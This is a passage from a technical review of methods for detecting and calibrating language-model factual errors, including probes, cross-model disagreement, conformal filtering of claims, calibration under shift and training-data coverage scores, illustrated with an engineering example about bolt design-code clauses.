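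Training the model to decline questions had the same limits. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined about 30% of the questions it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate for them rose only to 33%.

Associated errors were a minority overall, but they were concentrated on well-known people. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular group, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, or nearly a third of the errors about that group, compared with 1% of answers about the least popular group. An engineer's question about a major design code is closer to a question about a well-known person, because a model may strongly associate the code's name with the clause that engineers cite most often.

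Cheang and colleagues counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer did, which explains some of the overlap between associated errors and correct answers. But the errors also resembled correct answers in ways the selection didn't require, such as how strongly the model represented the name internally.

These results support a narrower use of probes. Probes are good at detecting when the model has nothing to recall, which is useful because most of Llama's errors were of that kind, but they are much worse at detecting when it has recalled the wrong thing. Even there, 0.69 is better than chance, and Tan and colleagues' probes did better still on repeated errors. Associated errors and repeated errors are not the same group, however, since some associated errors vary between samples.

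### Adding disagreement between models

When one model confidently repeats a wrong clause number, a second model may have learned the right one, or a different wrong one. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses this disagreement to detect confident errors, with a method that needs only the text of the answers.

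1. **Sample.** Five models of similar size, from different companies, each answer the question twice.
2. **Compare.** A separate network estimates the similarity in meaning $s$ of each pair of answers.
3. **Measure self-disagreement.** For the $n$ answers $r_k$ from the model under test, this is

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(r_k,r_j)$$

4. **Measure disagreement with the other models.** If $r_j^{(i)}$ is an answer from comparison model $i$, and there are $m$ such models, this is

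$$T = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s\bigl(r_k,r_j^{(i)}\bigr)$$

5. **Subtract.** The difference $E = T - A$ shows how much more the model disagrees with the others than with itself.

Hamidieh and colleagues call $A$ aleatoric and $E$ epistemic uncertainty, and use their sum as the total uncertainty. Since $E$ is defined as $T - A$, the sum equals $T$, the disagreement with the other models.

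Suppose the model under test always names clause 9, and similarity is 1 for the same clause and 0 for different ones. If one of four other models also names clause 9 and the other three name different clauses, then $A = 0$ and both $E$ and $T$ are 0.75. If all four name clause 9, $T$ is 0, even if clause 9 is wrong. If clause 9 is right but none of the four name it, $T$ is 1.

A network that compares whole sentences might rate "clause 6" and "clause 9" as nearly the same, so an engineer using this method would do better to compare the clause numbers directly.

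The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics. They compared two answers from each model with ten answers from one model, so both methods used ten answers. Across all tasks, $T$ had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for self-disagreement. The average gain was largest on HotpotQA, at 0.15. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

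Even among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, wrong answers had significantly higher $E$ than right ones. Some earlier systems used a second model only when the first model's answers varied, so they would miss these errors.

The gains are less certain on some tasks. Each task used only 100 questions per model, and the models answered 93–97% of the CoQA questions correctly, so the improvement of 0.14 on CoQA depends on three to seven errors per model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, $T$ had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the many valid ways of answering those questions, but different models may also have learned the same misconceptions.

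MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* reports that choosing comparison models from different companies worked better than the more complex selection methods the researchers tried. Noisy copies of the model under test helped less, perhaps because they kept many of its errors.

### When different models share an error

Training data from different companies overlap, so models can learn the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the share that both accept is

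$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, a second accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If the first model makes every error the second makes, both will accept 5%. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors gives about 2.5%, so comparing the models would miss half of the second model's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on true-or-false claims from five datasets. They used both the models' yes-or-no answers and probes of their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same one reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two models'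 accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

Probes also shared fewer errors than the models' answers did (9.1% compared with 13.3%), because the probes were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' answers jointly accepted were false. Half of all the claims in those tests were false, so this share would be lower in an answer that is mostly right.

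The researchers proved that some shared errors exist without knowing which claims are true. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This check showed that at least 2–11% of the claims that both models accepted on the three datasets were false. It can't detect an error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

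Shared errors are more likely on true-or-false questions, because two models that get one wrong necessarily give the same answer, while wrong answers to open questions can differ. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated an error. They improved detection by giving the first model's answer to a second model and training a probe on the second model's activity. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, using Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the AUROC for repeated errors from 0.83 to 0.88. Much of that gain may come from the larger model being able to answer more of the questions, since its probe alone reached 0.87.

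Different models can still agree very often when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It also reports that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. If that still holds, comparing today's best models may reveal less than comparing the small models in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, although better models also make fewer errors.

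Adding more models helps only if at least one of them is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models in a large group failed on the same 5.2% of problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test with open answers. On GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 questions, but each question has four options, so 52 random guesses would almost always include the right answer. Even when a model is right, the engineer still has to work out which one to believe.

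When every model disagrees with an answer key, the key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions on which all 37 tested models were marked wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 did on six others. Some of this agreement came from flawed questions. Studies of confident errors therefore need to recheck their labels, especially where models agree most.

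### Software designs with the same parts missing

An answer can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Iftikhar and Rausch (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to design a hospital billing system and a network of weather sensors. The models produced class diagrams, which show the parts of a program and how they relate. They generated 540 diagrams across three wordings of each task, three prompting methods and ten runs of each combination.

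The researchers measured stability as

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}$$

where the two variances describe how much the diagrams changed with the wording and between runs. GPT-4o mini had a perfect stability of 1 with all three prompting methods. But when the researchers compared the relationships in its diagrams with those in an expert design, its F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.22. Claude's diagrams hardly changed when the researchers repeated a prompt, yet several consistently omitted important relationships.

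None of the three models used the Observer pattern for the sensor network under any prompting method. In this standard design, some parts of a program register to receive updates when another part changes. The task description implied the need for the pattern but didn't name it.

The F1 scores may be too low, because each task had only one reference design and other designs might also work. The models were also small or old. But the study shows that a design can stay the same in every run and have the same omission each time, so consistency can make the omission hard to notice.

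An omission is harder to detect than a wrong clause number because methods that score claims can only assess what an answer states. If all ten bolt answers fail to mention that lubrication changes the tightening torque, every claim they make could receive full support. A second model might mention it, but different models can omit the same information. In *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026), every model tested made serious errors in the relationships between classes. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 included none of the management classes that appeared in the expert designs, and o1-preview included 10%.

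### Which errors each kind of evidence can reach

The table applies these findings to four possible faults in the bolt answer.

| Fault | Repeated answers | Probe on the same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses a new clause number each time | Usually reveal it | Usually reveals it | Usually reveal it |
| The model cites a famous clause that it associates with the code | Weak evidence | Weak evidence, perhaps better after training on similar errors | Reveal it if they don't make the same association |
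| The model repeats a wrong number from its training data | No evidence | No evidence unless the number conflicts with other knowledge | Reveal it if they learned from different texts |
| Every answer omits a necessary check | No evidence | No claim to score | Reveal it if one of them includes the check |

The studies don't show how common the second and third faults are among the errors a model repeats. Researchers could find out with a model whose training data are public, such as Pythia. They would collect its repeated errors, recheck the answer key, and search the training text for each wrong answer. Some errors would appear there as false statements, while others would only reflect names or terms that often occur together. Researchers could then test every score separately on the two groups, using subjects absent from the probes' training data, to see which errors can be detected from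 the model's internal states.

A second experiment could measure the effect of shared training data. Researchers would invent a design code and train several models on descriptions of it, varying how much of this material any two models shared. Some of the texts would contain the same false clause numbers. Some of these numbers should contradict other passages, and others should stand alone. If probes on new subjects detected only the contradictory ones, detecting the rest would require a differently trained model or the code itself. The overlap at which two models began to repeat the same false numbers would show how different their training data must be for comparing them to help detect errors.

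## Whether calibration on known questions carries over to new ones

A score can separate true claims from false ones without showing how far to trust a claim that scores 0.7. To find out, an engineer needs a calibration set, a collection of questions whose answers someone has checked. If 60% of the claims that scored about 0.7 on that set were true, the engineer can read 0.7 as a 60% chance of being true. But the engineer will use the score on new questions, such as one about a bolt under cyclic load, and the 60% may not hold if they differ much from those in the set.

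### Turning a score into a probability

Temperature scaling corrects confidence with a single constant, $T$, chosen to fit the calibration set. For a confidence $p$, the corrected value is

$$q = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a linear probe's total into a probability. At $T = 2$ this takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 60% becomes 55%. Fitting one constant takes little data, but it can't move a confidence across 50%. If claims given 90% are true only 30% of the time, no positive value of $T$ will correct them.

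Isotonic regression can fit a curve of any shape, as long as the curve never falls as the score rises. Suppose a calibration set has equal numbers of claims with scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, of which 50%, 40% and 60% are true, respectively. Because the share of true claims falls between the first two groups, the method merges them and assigns both 45%, while the third keeps 60%. This flexibility requires more data, since chance variation in a small set can distort the curve.

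Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the confidence that Qwen3-8B stated before answering. On SimpleQA's factual questions, this reduced the Brier score from 0.467, which is worse than picking confidences at random, to 0.027. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the score fell only from 0.046 to 0.041. Small models fail most SimpleQA questions, so the fitted curve probably assigns nearly all of them a low confidence. The same curve would be badly wrong for school mathematics.

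A low calibration error on one set of questions is weak evidence that the error will be low on another. In *Double-Calibration*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions using facts from a database, with a reliability estimate for each fact. The expected calibration error was 3–8% on one set of questions and 18–24% on a harder set.

### One answer or the model's success rate

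Someone who builds a calibration set also has to choose between recording whether one answer was right and recording how often the model answers correctly. Yang and colleagues call these targets "response calibration" and "capability calibration".

A model that names the right clause in 6 of 10 samples has a capability record of 0.6. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.15. The researchers used 100 samples, which reduces the error to 0.05. If the true rate is 0.6 and the engineer plans to ask four times, the chance of getting at least one right answer is $1 - 0.4^4$, or 97%. A single graded answer, recorded as 1 or 0, would give a wrong estimate of 100% or zero for that chance.

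The choice matters less for a score computed from the question alone. The gap between the two expected Brier scores doesn't depend on the confidence, so such a score has the same ideal curve under both targets, though single answers make the curve noisier. A score that also uses the answer could give 0.9 to the right clause and 0.1 to a wrong one. Response calibration rewards this, while capability calibration penalises both numbers for differing from 0.6.

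### Deleting claims to reach a target error rate

An engineer may not need a probability for every claim if the claims that remain after filtering are reliable enough. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a method for choosing the filtering cut-off based on a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

1. **Score.** Split each answer in the calibration set into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and check whether it is true.
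2. **Find the lowest safe threshold.** For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes this more simply as the highest score among the answer's false claims.
3. **Take a quantile.** Sort the $n$ thresholds from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
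4. **Delete.** In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this threshold.

In the earlier bolt example, the share of other answers that supported each claim was 1.0 for the preload principle, 0.7 for the tensile strength, and 0.2 for both the rolled threads and the clause number. If only the clause number is false, the lowest safe threshold is 0.2, which removes the clause number but also the true remark about rolled threads. If the strength value were false too, the threshold would be 0.7 and only the preload principle would remain.

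With 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, the position is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest threshold. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the rest, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the cut-off removes every false claim from the new answer.

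The argument holds regardless of the model or the quality of the score, but the method requires enough calibration answers. With eight answers and a 10% error rate, the cut-off would be the ninth-smallest threshold. There are only eight thresholds, so the method has to delete everything. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 answers, and with 99 the cut-off is the largest threshold.

### What the guarantee covers

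Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

if the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them together. When lower thresholds always keep more claims and no two thresholds tie, the probability is also at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$. In the example with 99 answers it is exactly 90%.

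The probability is an average over questions like those in the calibration set, and it may not hold for each one. Suppose 80% of an engineer's questions are about materials and 20% are about design codes. The filter could leave 97.5% of the materials answers free of false claims but only 60% of the design code answers, and the average would still be 90%. Another engineer who asks only about codes would then get false claims in 40% of the answers.

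The guaranteed rate is also an average over calibration sets. A particular set of 99 answers may produce a cut-off that is too lenient or too strict, which changes the true rate by about three percentage points either way. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about nine points, though some of that came from testing on only 25 answers.

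### How much the filter deletes

Ranking claims at random would also satisfy the guarantee, but only by deleting nearly all of them. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets, scoring each claim by how many of five other answers contained it. The share of biographies with no false claims rose from about 25% to 80%, but the method removed roughly half the claims. The share of answers without errors rose by about 15 percentage points for both Google queries and mathematics, with a quarter of the claims removed for the queries and only a tenth for mathematics.

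In one case, GPT-4 wrote a paragraph about the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, covering his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. The filtered version gave his years of birth and death and called him a political activist from Bessarabia. That still answers a request for a biography, but a bolt recommendation filtered the same way might keep the general advice and omit the size.

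The usual measure of success hides this, because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often any claim survived filtering and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. Although they gave the models a reference text with each question, many answers were empty or uninformative when the target was high. A larger scoring model didn't reliably help. A small entailment classifier that compared each claim with the reference did as well as language models that needed over 100 times as much computation.

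Deleting claims is especially harmful when they depend on each other, because removing one step can make the next meaningless. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead draws complete answers from the part of the model's distribution where claims score above a threshold, which it sets using a calibration set. It reports that these answers are more useful than filtered ones at the same target, particularly when claims are closely linked.

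### Making claims less specific

Deletion is also too blunt for an answer with only one claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) instead makes the claim vaguer until it is likely enough to be true.

The method samples 100 answers from Llama 3 8B and uses GPT-4o to group them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the groups closest to it in meaning to form larger and larger sets. For each set, GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set but not those outside it. For example, if the answers to "What is the largest US city?" are Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, the claim for the set containing Los Angeles and New York is "a coastal city".

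The researchers use a calibration set to choose what share of the 100 answers a claim has to cover. They can't use a simple quantile because vaguer claims don't always follow logically from more specific ones. Instead, they test each possible share separately and keep those for which the data rule out an error rate above the limit. This guarantees that, with high probability over calibration sets, the error rate stays below that limit.

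One question asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The model's most common answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". Dropping the part about central or eastern Ukraine made the claim true. On SimpleQA, these vaguer answers were right more often than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o had to give specific answers, which is harder. The method also did much better than declining to answer the questions with the least agreement. The answers became steadily less informative as the required share rose.

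This method could make the change described earlier, from naming a clause to naming the part of the code on fatigue. It suits a bolt size less well, because nobody can order a bolt "between 12 and 16 millimetres". It also depends on the samples containing the truth or something near it. If all 100 answers name clause 9, the method has no basis for widening the claim.

The computation required is another obstacle, so Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 finished rewrites to make a claim vaguer in one step. The trained versions made claims in biographies more accurate and matched the requested level of confidence better than the original model did.

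### When the new questions or settings differ

All of these methods assume that the calibration set matches later use. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well thresholds hold up when it doesn't. For each of 19 scores, they chose thresholds to flag a target share of wrong answers in a calibration set of 500 questions, then measured the share of wrong answers flagged among 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the average gap between the two shares across all targets from 0 to 1.

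| Score | Llama 3 8B, calibrated on TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, on Google queries | Llama 3 8B, on school mathematics | GPT-4o mini, on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.045 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 | 0.115 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.142 |
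| Classifier on internal activity | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | – |

A gap of 0.255 means an engineer who wanted to catch 70% of errors might catch only about 45%. Only four of the 19 scores, including semantic entropy, kept the gap below 0.10 in every test. Kernel language entropy often ranks answers better than semantic entropy does, but its thresholds carried over less well from mathematics to trivia. Similar questions weren't always the best source of thresholds. For semantic entropy with GPT-4o mini, thresholds from Google queries worked better on TriviaQA than thresholds from TriviaQA itself, with a gap of 0.029 rather than 0.060.

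A prompt's wording can matter as well as its subject. Bakman and colleagues found that one or two typos or an earlier conversation hardly affected how well most scores ranked the answers. An instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation worsened the rankings more, especially for scores that use GPT-4o mini's token probabilities. Scores that compare several answers were less affected.

The guarantee on filtered claims also fails when the data change. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for Qwen3-4B using Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-checked GPT-4 claims. The share of error-free answers then fell below the target, with the largest shortfall in mathematics. Filtering with some scores based on an entailment classifier kept the share above the target, but it removed many more true claims and was less robust with other models.

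In another test, the researchers replaced some true claims with false ones plausible enough that a model accepted them as its own, and factuality fell sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored factuality if they were at least as common there as in the new answers, but also left far more answers empty. An engineer could therefore prepare for a known kind of error, but would have to guess how common it will be.

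A guarantee can fail even when the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the temperature and the precision of the model's stored numbers. They used multiple-choice questions, for which conformal prediction keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. The kept options should include the right answer 90% of the time.

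Suppose four options have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the second option is right, and the cut-off is 15%. At a temperature of 2, the second option has a probability of 26% and stays. At 0.5, its probability is 12%, so the same cut-off removes it.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, at a temperature of 0.5 and low precision. With a cut-off calibrated at the same settings, the sets of answer options contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. With cut-offs from the other 11 combinations of settings, the average was 63.9%, and with the worst combination for each model it was 50.8%. The drop was much smaller on some other datasets, and they found no rule for predicting its size. Using the most cautious of the 12 cut-offs restored the coverage in nearly every case, but left more options in each set.

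These experiments don't cover open answers, but the lesson applies to any cut-off that uses token probabilities. Anyone who runs a model should recalibrate the cut-off after changing the model's settings, but people who use a hosted model may not know when the provider has changed them.

### Combining scores

Scores that fail in different ways could compensate for each other. Bakman and colleagues combined all 19 scores, using 100 checked answers to put them on a common scale. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, where higher is better.

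| Method | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average after standardising | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Isotonic regression, then a linear model | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Isotonic regression, then a decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

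The linear model matched or beat the best single score in every column. Its practical advantage is larger than that comparison suggests, because nobody knows in advance which single score will be best. The decision tree did badly, perhaps because 100 answers are too few to train one on 19 scores. The calibration answers came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the results don't show whether a combination carries over to new datasets better than the individual scores do.

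Methods performed worse on long answers. The best one asked the model new questions about each claim and scored its answers, but these scores ranked claims less well than they ranked short trivia answers. The method also did worse across 38 varied topics than on biographies.

### How grading distorts the comparison

Measuring calibration requires deciding which answers are right, and automatic grading makes mistakes. Many studies have used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. If the reference is "clause 9", the answer "The fatigue check for this joint is in clause 9" has an F1 score of 0.33, because eight of its ten words aren't in the reference. The wrong answer "clause 6" scores 0.5, so a grader using the common pass mark of 0.5 would accept it and reject the correct answer.

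*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how grading mistakes can distort comparisons between uncertainty methods. Mistakes unrelated to a method's score pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. But ROUGE wrongly fails some long, correct answers, and the probability of a whole answer also falls with length. A method that uses this probability as its score therefore tends to give those answers low confidence, and the grading mistakes make the method look more accurate than it is. In tests covering eight uncertainty methods and seven ways of grading, even answer length appeared competitive at detecting errors under word-overlap grading, but it ranked last when language models did the grading. The language models' grades also agreed best with the researchers' own grades on 450 answers.

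*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the distortion can be large. For Mistral 7B on Google queries, replacing ROUGE with GPT-4o mini as the grader lowered the AUROC of a score based on average token probability from 0.85 to 0.58, and that of semantic entropy from 0.84 to 0.73. But for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Unlike Santilli and colleagues, this study found that answer length remained a useful sign of errors.

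Language models are better graders but still biased. Suppose Model A gets 70% of its answers right and Model B 72%. A judge accepts 95% of the right answers from both, but also 30% of A's wrong answers and 10% of B's, perhaps because A writes more persuasively. A then scores 75.5% and B 71.2%. Checking some of each model's answers by hand would give estimates of the judge's error rates, which could be used to correct the scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using one correction for both models, which can rank the worse model higher with high apparent confidence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that, when a judge was strongly biased, error margins computed from its uncorrected grades never included the true value.

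The same problem affects any guarantee that relies on automatic labels. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof works with any definition of a true claim, including "a claim that a fact-checking program accepts". If that program accepts false clause numbers, the 90% is only the probability that it would accept every remaining claim. Mohri and Hashimoto checked their claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

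## How engineers have proposed to score a model's answer

Engineers have long had to decide how far test results carry over to new cases, and they usually trust a model only within the range where tests support it. For example, an aerodynamic model might match wind-tunnel measurements to within 5% at speeds of Mach 0.7 to 0.85 and wing angles of −5° to +10°. Outside those ranges the model may still be right, but nobody knows how large its errors could be.

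Computer simulation has a formal version of this rule, which Highfield (2026) explains in three parts in *How Science Works*. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that the equations represent the real system well enough for the purpose. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much the prediction could vary, given everything not known exactly. Providers of language models publish benchmark scores, but these don't specify a range of questions for which a model's advice on bolts has a known accuracy.

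### Coverage, closeness and stability

In late 2025 Jadair, an engineer with twenty years in aerospace, proposed that language models report something like this range with each answer. The proposal has three scores:

- **Topic coverage:** how much text on the topic the model saw in training. High coverage scores 95%, moderate 66% and low 33%.
- **Closeness to known cases:** whether the question falls inside the range of the training examples, and how near it is to any of them. The score is 95% for inside and near, 75% for inside but far, 50% for outside but near, and 25% for outside and far.
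- **Stability:** how little the answer changes when the user rewords the question, or when the software switches off random parts of the network. The scores are 95%, 75% and 50%.

Multiplying the three gives the overall confidence. Jadair worked through two examples.

| Question | Coverage | Closeness | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these symptoms mean I have Lyme disease? | 95% | 25% | 50% | 12% |
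| What is the minimum wire gauge for a 20-amp circuit? | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Many medical texts cover Lyme disease, but one person's symptoms may not closely match any known case and could fit several illnesses. Electrical codes answer the wiring question directly. Jadair would then combine the chance of an error with its consequences, as aerospace risk assessments do. Either error could be serious, but the diagnosis is more likely to be wrong, so it is a high risk and the wire gauge is a medium one.

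Jadair chose the percentages for illustration and lists several other weaknesses. Coverage doesn't reflect the quality or age of the training text, or whether its sources conflict. It is hard to define "inside the range" for questions in ordinary language, and companies may not want to reveal what their models trained on. Stability tests take several times as much computation. Jadair also acknowledges that multiplying the three scores together treats them as independent, although they are surely related.

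### What multiplying the scores assumes

The product is correct if each score is the probability that some condition holds, the answer is right exactly when all three conditions hold, and the conditions are independent. If only the last assumption fails, the probability $P$ that all three hold still lies within known limits. For scores $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$\max(0,\ a+b+c-2) \le P \le \min(a,b,c)$$

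If three conditions each score 95%, each fails 5% of the time. If no two ever fail together, one of them fails 15% of the time, so $P$ is 85%. If they always fail together, $P$ is 95%. If they fail independently, $P$ is 86%, close to the bottom of the range. For the Lyme question, the limits are 0% and 25%.

The conditions probably tend to fail together, because a model trained on little text about a topic will also have fewer examples close to the question and give less stable answers. Multiplying the scores then counts the same doubt up to three times. Multiplying also keeps every answer from scoring above 86%, even the textbook principle about preload. An engineer with a set of checked answers could avoid the problem by fitting a formula that predicts correctness from the three scores, much as Bakman and colleagues did with 19 scores.

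The wiring question also leaves out the wire's metal, and the right gauge is different for copper and aluminium. As with the missing load in the bolt question, a model's answers will look perfectly stable if they are always based on the same assumption.

### Whether training-data coverage predicts accuracy

The evidence for a coverage score goes back to *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model with public training data, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

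People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't harder in themselves. The researchers also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for some questions. Its accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many such documents, which is good evidence that the documents had helped the model answer correctly.

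In one of their checks, when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. Under Jadair's proposal, a design code named in thousands of texts could therefore score well on coverage even if few of them give the number of its clause on fatigue.

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, measured coverage by similarity of meaning. For a question $q$ and $n$ pieces of training text $x_i$, they computed the density

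$$D(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x_i, q)$$

where $K$ is large for texts close in meaning to the question and near zero for unrelated ones. They then added paraphrases of 1,000 exam questions to the data for fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. Both the density around those questions and the model's accuracy on them rose.

The results were mixed when the researchers measured density in a model's original training data. They tested how well Pythia 6.9B predicted a text, not whether it answered correctly. Passages with many close neighbours in the data were easier to predict, but the relationship reversed when the researchers estimated density from a random sample of the data. For exam questions, higher density made the correct answer only slightly easier to predict.

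Jadair later cited both papers in support of the framework, using Kandpal and colleagues' result as evidence for closeness. That result supports coverage, because Kandpal and colleagues counted documents and didn't measure how far a question was from them. *LMD3* is more relevant to closeness, though mainly for fine-tuning.

Later studies have confirmed that coverage matters and refined the explanation. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with how often a name appears in the training data, for every model it tested whose data are public. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. They fitted the formula

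$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that a linear probe uses, $P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation in quality across the models, and 74–94% within a single model family. An engineer could look up $S$ without seeing any training data. But the formula predicts the average quality of references on a topic, and can't show which of the ten are invented.

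Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that newer models have stored most of them. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it after reading the original text that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33% when asked in other ways. The share stored differed by only a few percentage points between well-known and obscure facts, but the share recalled often differed by more than 25. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly. For these models, low coverage in the training data seems to make a fact hard to recall more often than it prevents the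 fact from being stored. This may not hold for clause numbers in a design code that few websites reproduce, since companies are more likely to train on Wikipedia.

When a model's training data is secret, a public collection of text can partly take its place. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public collection of 4 trillion tokens to decide when a model should search for information. The system searches if the names in a question are rare in the collection, or if the model's answer links two names that never appear near each other there. Although the collection was the training data of a different model, the method improved GPT-5-chat's accuracy by 8.7 and 5.5 percentage points over the best alternative on two sets of questions. Min and colleagues warn that a claim linking two names is probably a guess if they never appear together, but finding them together doesn't confirm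 the claim, because the text may say something else about them.

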